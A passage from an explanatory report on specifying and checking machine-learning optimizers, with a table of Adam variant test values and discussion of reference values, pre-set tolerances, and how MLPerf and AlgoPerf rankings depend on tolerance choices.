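|---|---|---|
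| Adam as published | 0.990 | 0.661 |
| ε inside the square root | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| ε added before bias correction | 0.760 | 0.509 |
| No bias correction | 2.403 | 2.163 |
| Lazy Adam, batch 2 misses the parameter | 0.990 | 0 |

Every row is different, so an implementer who gets the wrong numbers can often tell which choice caused the error. However, test values check only the learning rule.

The best evidence for this measure comes from the radiomics teams. Their disagreements almost disappeared as they compared their programs with agreed reference values, though clearer definitions helped too. A small test by Ma and colleagues, who supplied missing details, also suggests that filling gaps in the text works.

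A specification should state in advance how close results must be to count as a match, because researchers who decide this after seeing the results can nearly always find a standard that fits. As of 2024, MLPerf's submission rules allowed reviewers to waive problems that together changed performance by less than 2%. This gives competitors a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that such limits make programs agree more closely.

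The AlgoPerf results show how much the choice of tolerance can affect a ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier and re-ranked the same programs using the same training runs, Schedule-Free AdamW in JAX rose from fifth place to first, and the PyTorch version fell from first to third. The real AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second.
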